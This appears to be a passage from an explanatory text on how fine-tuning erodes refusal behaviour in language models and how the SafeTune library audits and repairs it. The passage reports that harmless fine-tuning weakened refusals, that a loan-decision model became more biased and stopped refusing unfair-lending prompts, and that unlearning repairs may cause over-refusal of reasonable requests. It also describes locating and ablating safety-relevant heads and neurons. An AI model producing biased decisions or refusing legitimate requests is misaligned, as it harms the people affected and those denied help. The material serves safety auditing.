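The shop concludes that training on medicine descriptions weakened the circuit for refusing dose questions, and that changes in the outputs of four attention heads account for roughly 70% of the weakening. This conclusion doesn't cover reworded dose questions or long conversations, which the shop would have to test separately.

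If the separation had fallen to 5.1 while refusals stayed at 96%, the shop could report a change in the activations but no loss of safety on these questions. If refusals had fallen while the separation stayed at 8.0, the model would be unsafe and the shop would have measured in the wrong place. In both cases, the shop should base its release decision on the refusals.

### SafeTune

Developers can use existing software for part of this work. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, September 2026) describes SafeTune, a library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models. SafeTune measures the average refusal rate over seven collections of harmful requests, and separately counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. It can also locate the refusal direction, along with neurons and heads that may matter for safety, and score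 the neurons by what happens when it ablates them.

SafeTune also offers four kinds of repair. A developer can edit the weights after fine-tuning, repeat the fine-tuning with a safety constraint, train the model to unlearn harmful answers, or change its activations as it runs. The same tests then compare the model before and after the repair.

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and 15 of the 16 resulting checkpoints refused less than the originals. The size of the drop depended heavily on the combination of model and data. Training on code lowered the average refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.3 in Qwen3-4B. Refusal rates also varied with the test used. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one collection and 22.1% in another.

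General tests can also miss the rules that matter most to a particular business. In one case study, a model was fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5% on general harmful requests, but from 8.3% to zero on prompts that invited unfair lending. The share of responses that showed bias rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model had rarely refused the lending prompts even before fine-tuning, and the best repair only brought refusals back to 8.3%.

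SafeTune covers behaviour, location and ablation, but its published comparisons have no noise floor. Each result comes from one run with one seed, so a drop of 0.3 or 2.8 points may be ordinary variation. Repair by unlearning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, well above the original model's 78.1%, but this average doesn't show whether the repaired model has also begun to refuse reasonable requests.
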